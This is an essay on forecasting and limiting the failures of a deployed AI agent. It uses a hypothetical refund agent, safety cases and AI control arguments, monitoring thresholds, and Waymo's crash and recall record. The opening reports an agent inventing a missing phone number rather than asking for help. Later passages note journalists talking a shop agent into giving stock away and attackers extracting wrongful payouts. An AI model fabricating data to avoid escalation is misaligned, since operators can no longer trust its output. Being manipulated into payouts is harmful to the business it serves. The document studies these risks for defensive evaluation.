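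An automated test that checked only whether the app was published would have recorded a success. The invented phone number is the most useful finding for the retailer, because an agent that invents a missing phone number might also invent a missing order number. Kapoor and colleagues think their own instructions may have encouraged the invention, because they had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. The retailer should therefore be careful about rewarding its agent for involving staff less often.

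### What a handful of runs can show

One success proves that something is possible. It says little about how often it will happen, as an agent that succeeds one time in twenty could still succeed on its only attempt. Several clean runs are also weak evidence. The rule of three is inaccurate for very small samples, but the exact calculation behind it gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

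| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |

Kapoor and colleagues accept this and say that such trials can't rank agents, because one agent's results may vary more between runs than the agents differ from each other. They mainly want to discover the most an agent can do, so that others have time to prepare, whereas the retailer wants to know what its agent will usually do.

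The difference affects which interventions to count. Kapoor and colleagues reasonably excluded the four that were unrelated to the agent's ability. But if the refund agent crashes every Friday, or the courier's website blocks it, someone at the retailer has to step in each time. Those interruptions are part of the target environment, so the retailer should count them all.

A few trials can still reveal new kinds of failure. In an essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues recount that Anthropic's office-shop agent made a profit every week in its second phase, yet journalists at the Wall Street Journal needed only one run to talk it into giving everything away.

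The refund agent handles thousands of short tasks, so the retailer can get both kinds of evidence. It could begin by having the agent draft every reply while an employee approves or rejects it. The number of rejections will be too low if employees start to approve drafts without reading them, which is likely after a few hundred good ones. To measure this, the retailer can plant 50 drafts with known errors and stop them from going out. If employees catch 40, they are catching about 80% of errors. Should they also reject 240 of the agent's own drafts with good reason, the true number of errors is probably about

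240 / 0.8 = 300

This assumes that the planted errors are as easy to spot as the real ones, so the retailer should copy them from mistakes the agent made in the silent run.

Next, the agent could answer a random 5% of emails by itself, about 500 a month, with the payout cap in place and staff checking its decisions the same day. The sample has to be random because if staff hand over only simple emails, the agent's record won't show how it handles harder ones. This stage provides the first real evidence of how customers respond to the agent. It probably won't show how determined attackers respond, because a trial on 5% of the inbox gives them little reason to try.

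### Checking the forecast afterwards

The retailer can test its own forecasting at each stage. Before the supervised trial, it can record the error rate from the silent run for each type of email, then compare these rates with the trial's results. Few developers have published such comparisons. In the most detailed one, OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

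The retailer should make the same comparison. If the silent run predicted 318 errors a month and the form predicted 100, the silent run was worth the trouble only if its prediction is closer to the trial's result. At those rates, 500 emails would produce about 16 errors or about 5, so one month is usually enough to tell the two forecasts apart. One month isn't enough to distinguish 318 from 400, which would produce 20 errors.

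The retailer should also check whether the errors are of the kinds it expected. Suppose the trial produces 16 errors, as forecast, but 9 of them occur after a customer has replied to the agent's questions. The silent run contained no such replies, so it can't have predicted those errors. The agent must have made fewer errors than forecast on first emails, and the errors in later exchanges happened to make up the difference. If conversations are longer the next month, the forecast will be wrong.

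## Deciding whether to deploy, and writing the argument down

The invented retailer estimates that 4% of its 10,000 monthly emails will be of new types. The refund agent would make errors on 30% of those and 1% of the rest, for a total of 216 ordinary errors a month. Another 200 hostile messages would lead to about one large wrongful payout. If an ordinary error costs $20 on average, these errors would cost $4,320 a month, and the payout would add $5,000.

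The retailer should judge the two results separately. Staff performance is a reasonable standard for ordinary errors. In the silent run, staff were wrong on 208 emails in a month, 170 that the agent got right and 38 that it also got wrong, so 216 errors by the agent would be about as good. For large payouts, the retailer tolerates one per 100,000 messages, or one every ten months, and the forecast is ten times that rate.

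The result for ordinary errors is fragile. If 8% of emails are of new types instead of 4%, the total is

9,200 × 1% + 800 × 30% = 92 + 240 = 332

which is 60% more than staff make. The silent run itself counted 318 errors by the agent, and a retailer with such a measurement should trust it over the forecast. The forecast is still useful because the retailer can change one part of it at a time. Doubling the number of hostile messages, for example, adds $5,000 a month to the expected loss but only one more failure to a total of more than 200.

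### Refuse, narrow, cap or train

Suppose the retailer could narrow the inputs by giving the agent only emails from logged-in customers about a single order. Staff would answer the other 2,000 or so. The restriction would remove half the emails of new types and all but 10 of the hostile messages. Training might halve the error rate on new types, to 15%. The table compares these options with a $500 payout cap and with not deploying the agent.

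| Response | Agent's ordinary errors a month | Large wrongful payouts a month | Large payouts tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy unchanged | 216 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refuse to deploy | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Narrow the inputs | 138 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Cap payouts at $500 | 216 | 1 | 1 |
| Train for the gaps | 156 | 1 | 0.1 |

Training clearly reduces ordinary errors, but it does not improve the result that was unacceptable. It also changes the system, so the retailer would have to repeat its tests. Training against known attacks might reduce the large payouts, but the results with the Go programs suggest that it might not stop new attacks.

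The cap reduces the loss from the agent's worst mistakes to a tolerable level, but it doesn't make mistakes less frequent and leaves no margin. A bad month with 20 successful attacks would still cost $10,000, when the allowance is $500. Human approval without a cap would not be enough. If staff had to approve every refund over $100 and caught 80% of the wrongful ones, 0.2 a month would still get through, which is twice the tolerable number.

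Narrowing meets the target only if the login keeps attackers out, and some attackers may open accounts. Narrowing and capping together leave much more room for error, because the retailer would then expect 0.05 large payouts a month from the 8,000 emails and could tolerate 0.8.

Refusing to deploy the agent has drawbacks too, because staff would have to answer every message and would go on making their 208 errors. Refusing is still the best response when no limit outside the agent can contain the damage. A payment system can cap a refund, but nothing similar limits the harm to a customer whose address the agent gives to a violent former partner. If the agent could reveal addresses and the retailer couldn't remove that access, the retailer should probably keep the agent out of the inbox.

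### Why a single openness score hides the problem

It would be convenient to combine everything into one score. Suppose an assessor rates two inboxes from 0 to 10 on four factors and takes the average:

| | Variety | Novelty | Hostility | Stakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox A, behind a login | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Inbox B, open to anyone | 4 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 |

Inbox A might produce 332 ordinary errors a month and no large payouts, costing $6,640. Inbox B might produce 216 errors and one large payout, costing $9,320 in an ordinary month and about $104,000 in a bad one. They also need different remedies, because a payout cap would barely help A and better handling of strange requests wouldn't fix B's main problem.

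Changing the weights in the average wouldn't fix this, because the factors multiply. If no hostile message can reach the agent, the expected loss from attacks is zero however much money it controls, but an average would still rise with the amount of money. The car industry's ratings don't have this problem, because a hazard that can't injure anyone gets no Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), however often the situation arises.

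An average can also improve even if the harm stays the same. If training halved inbox B's novelty rating, its score would fall from 5 to 4.5, but attackers would take as much money as before. An assessor who needs a short summary could report the forecast for each serious kind of failure next to the limit for that failure.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case has a main claim, divided into smaller claims that are each specific enough to support with evidence. It also includes the assumptions under which the evidence is relevant, so that someone else can check the argument.

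Several bodies have published guidance on writing a safety case. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous vehicles, requires one but sets no pass mark, such as a number of miles. The developer must argue that the vehicle is safe enough and address the hazards and weaknesses the standard lists. York University's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments, known as SACE, covers the steps from defining the operating context to verifying the design, with a separate stage for what happens when the system leaves that context. Osborne and Hawkins, who worked on SACE, explain that the context comes first because engineers can demonstrate safety only within a defined scope of operation.

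Researchers have more recently adapted the method to advanced AI models. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues distinguish arguments that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The payout cap belongs to the second kind because it works however badly the agent behaves. Korbak and colleagues outlined a full safeguards case in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), for a hypothetical agent that might leak data from the company using it. Testers try to make a model leak data in a copy of the working environment. The argument depends partly on the claim that the safeguards work at least as well in the real environment as in the copy.

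If the refund agent has a $500 cap but its inputs haven't been narrowed, the main claim in the case might be that wrongful payouts over $100 cost no more than $500 a month on average.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| No payout exceeds $500 | Tests of the payment software | Nobody changes the software |
| Ordinary emails cause at most 0.5 such payouts a month | 60,000 clean messages in a silent run | At most 4% of emails are of new types |
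| Hostile messages cause at most 0.5 a month | 1,200 hostile test messages without a success | At most 200 a month, from people no more skilled than the testers |

Without writing this down, the retailer could easily forget to leave any allowance for attackers. Earlier, it needed 30,000 clean messages to show that large wrongful payouts were rare enough under the cap. But that evidence is consistent with up to one such payout a month from ordinary emails, which is the whole allowance. Splitting the allowance equally between ordinary emails and attacks doubles the silent run from three months to six.

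Much of the argument depends on its assumptions. Suppose 4% of the emails in the silent run, or 2,400, were of types that were new when they arrived. If the agent made no large wrongful payouts on those emails, the rule of three shows only that it makes at most one per 800 new-type emails. That allows up to 0.5 such payouts a month if 400 new-type emails arrive each month, but up to one if 800 arrive, and the case then fails even though every test result is the same.

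The assumption about attackers is weaker still. The retailer can recalculate if 400 hostile messages arrive, but the 1,200 tests no longer support any estimate if a more skilled attacker appears.

### Whether a safety case only justifies what was already decided

People usually write a safety case when they want to deploy something, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. The best-known example is the Nimrod, an RAF patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod a few years before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

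Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that a team trying to show that a system is safe is prone to confirmation bias. She thinks its analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a team without one still has an argument, but nobody else can inspect it. Reviewers could find the exceeded allowance in the table above within minutes, but would probably miss it in a folder of test reports. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment. Some authors go further and have reviewers search for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons a claim might be false even if the evidence for it is correct.

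These replies are good but incomplete. Reviewers may depend on the developer for work, and they can find a gap between a claim and its evidence more easily than a hazard nobody listed. The retailer can reduce the problem by setting its limits before the silent run and paying someone to argue against deployment. The most convincing protection is to state each assumption so that events after launch can prove it wrong.

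### Turning assumptions into limits

Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that developers of automated vehicles can reduce but never eliminate the uncertainty of an open world. Developers should therefore document their assumptions about the environment, check them in the field and, in severe cases, ground the fleet until they have dealt with the problem. Nolte and colleagues add that this uncertainty affects any system in an open environment, whether or not it uses machine learning.

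UL 4600 has a similar device called a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold that shows when a claim in the safety case may be false. The refund agent's indicators might be these:

| Assumption | Measurement | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 4% new types | Staff sort 250 random emails a week | 17 of a new type | Send unfamiliar types to staff |
| At most 200 hostile messages | Staff and filters count them | 200 in four weeks | Admit only logged-in customers |
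| At most one large wrongful payout a month | Staff check large payouts daily | Three in a month | Agent only drafts replies |
| Same model, prompt and tools | Log of changes | Any change | Repeat the tests first |

The limit has to allow for chance. If 4% of emails are of new types, a weekly sample of 250 contains ten on average and reaches the limit of 17 by chance about once a year. If the share rises to 8%, the average is 20, and the sample reaches the limit in nearly four weeks out of five. A lower limit would catch the change sooner but send work to staff unnecessarily more often, and people who get many false alarms start to ignore them.

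The payout limit shows that a monitor can be useful even if it doesn't prevent the first failure. In a bad month with 20 successful attacks, the third would occur after about five days. If staff then stopped the agent from paying refunds, the retailer would lose $1,500 instead of $10,000. This works because refunds are small and frequent. A limit of three would not help if even one failure would be unacceptable to the retailer.

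The count of hostile messages is the least reliable measurement, because the attacks that staff and filters recognise are mostly the ones that fail. Payments are harder to disguise, so the retailer should also look for many refunds going to one bank account.

### Noticing that the system has left its ODD

Osborne and Hawkins think an autonomous system will inevitably move outside its defined context sometimes. It may then have to hand over to a person, perform a manoeuvre to minimise risk, or continue under tighter restrictions.

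For the refund agent, ordinary software can check some boundaries before the agent reads anything, such as whether the sender has logged in or the email has an attachment. Other boundaries depend on what the email means. If the agent has to decide whether a request is unfamiliar, it may miss exactly the requests that confuse it. A separate classifier helps somewhat, and the retailer can test it on one-off emails from the sample. Some changes, such as a sudden rise in referrals, show up only in the totals.

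The system must detect when it is outside the ODD and also act on that. Waymo's car detected the flooded road but drove on anyway. The retailer should therefore test both steps by sending emails that fall outside the ODD and checking that they reach a member of staff and that no money moves.

### How robotaxis enter new places

Waymo has moved one system into many environments, so its record is the best available test of this approach. When Waymo enters a new city, it compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and adjusts the software where necessary (Waymo, 2025). In the later stages, described in its 2026 announcements, the cars first drive themselves with a specialist on board, then carry employees with nobody at the wheel, then take riders from a waiting list, and finally serve anyone with the app. In Houston, the waiting-list stage lasted about six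 months and had more than 100,000 riders. In Dallas, Waymo leaves freeways until last.

Waymo (2025) describes a similar process for new weather such as winter conditions: structured tests, simulation and driving on real roads, followed by guidelines on when the cars may operate in local conditions. The Denver Gazette (2025) reports that a Waymo manager told Boston officials in July 2025 that the company had not yet validated driverless operation in snow, which is the kind of statement an ODD is supposed to make possible.

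Waymo publishes crash rates for five metropolitan areas, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The table gives crashes with any reported injury, per million miles.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
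| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human rate varies by a factor of 3.4 between areas, but Waymo's varies by a factor of only 1.7. A simple forecast using the combined rate of 0.68 from the three areas with the most miles would have predicted about 14 injury crashes in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. The actual numbers were about 11 and 7. This calculation was made in hindsight from overlapping periods, but it is decent evidence that performance on city streets carried over.

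An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general picture. IIHS, an American research institute funded by car insurers, used data from 2021 to 2024 and found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68%. The difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin. Waymo had only just started in Austin and the sample was small, so one could learn very little about the launch from that early figure.

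The record covers the places and conditions that Waymo chose and prepared for. Waymo operates in 15 cities but charts only those with enough miles for a comparison. The human benchmarks exclude freeways, and neither dataset includes much snow. The total distance is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death. However, Waymo drove those miles with several versions of its software, and its table counts deaths together with serious injuries.

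### What the recalls reveal

Waymo's cars did much worse in freeway construction zones. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began to install new software on 16 June and to resume freeway service on 25 June.

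The fix didn't stop the incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In one case, which *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates to 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway. California restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 vehicles but had no final remedy for closed lanes.

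Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before it offered public rides there (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Neither that experience nor official approval revealed the problem. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026), three months before another state agency imposed the freeway ban.

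Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses also seems not to have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before the bus had finished signalling. Streetsblog NYC (2026), an outlet critical of Waymo, says the cars kept passing buses illegally after the update.

The good crash figures and the freeway ban are compatible. Rivers notes that the 11 closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a table of injury crashes. Even if one had injured a construction worker, it would hardly have changed an average over 271 million miles. The crash table is good evidence about ordinary city driving, but a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars near construction crews needs evidence like the recalls, which show how the cars behave in one dangerous condition.

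The limits and responses reduced the harm. Waymo's safety committee met the day after the April and May incidents, and Waymo could withdraw from freeways while still serving city streets. But in the autumn, incidents continued for more than a month and, according to the state, recurred despite corrective actions and restrictions. Because a fix can leave the cause in place, if the retailer suspends its agent after a limit is reached, it should restart the agent only after retesting it on cases like the ones that failed, including some the developers haven't seen.

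### Why the record may not transfer to general-purpose agents

Driving is one task with fairly stable rules. Phoenix and Atlanta differ in many ways, but both have lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians, and braking works the same way. A general-purpose agent may book travel and then edit a database, and success at one is much weaker evidence that it will succeed at the other. The agent's underlying model may also change every few months.

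Most other road users are also trying to avoid a crash. Someone who discovers how to confuse a robotaxi has to be near one to do it, but someone with a working attack on an agent can send it to thousands of inboxes in an hour.

Waymo also owns every car, so it could narrow the ODD for its whole fleet on the day of the flood. The developer of a general-purpose model can withdraw the model, but the companies that use it choose its tools, permissions and instructions, and the developer may not know which of them let it pay refunds.

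Crashes are also easier to count than an agent's mistakes. US law requires companies to report them, and Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage. The other companies don't, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. Nobody collects equivalent figures for AI agents, and many of their mistakes go unnoticed, for example when a customer wrongly receives $40 and has little reason to report it.

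The refund agent is closer to a robotaxi than to a general assistant because it has one job, one owner and an error rate that can be compared with that of humans. Its fallback is easier than a robotaxi's, because an email can wait an hour for a member of staff, while a car that stops in a freeway lane may cause a crash.
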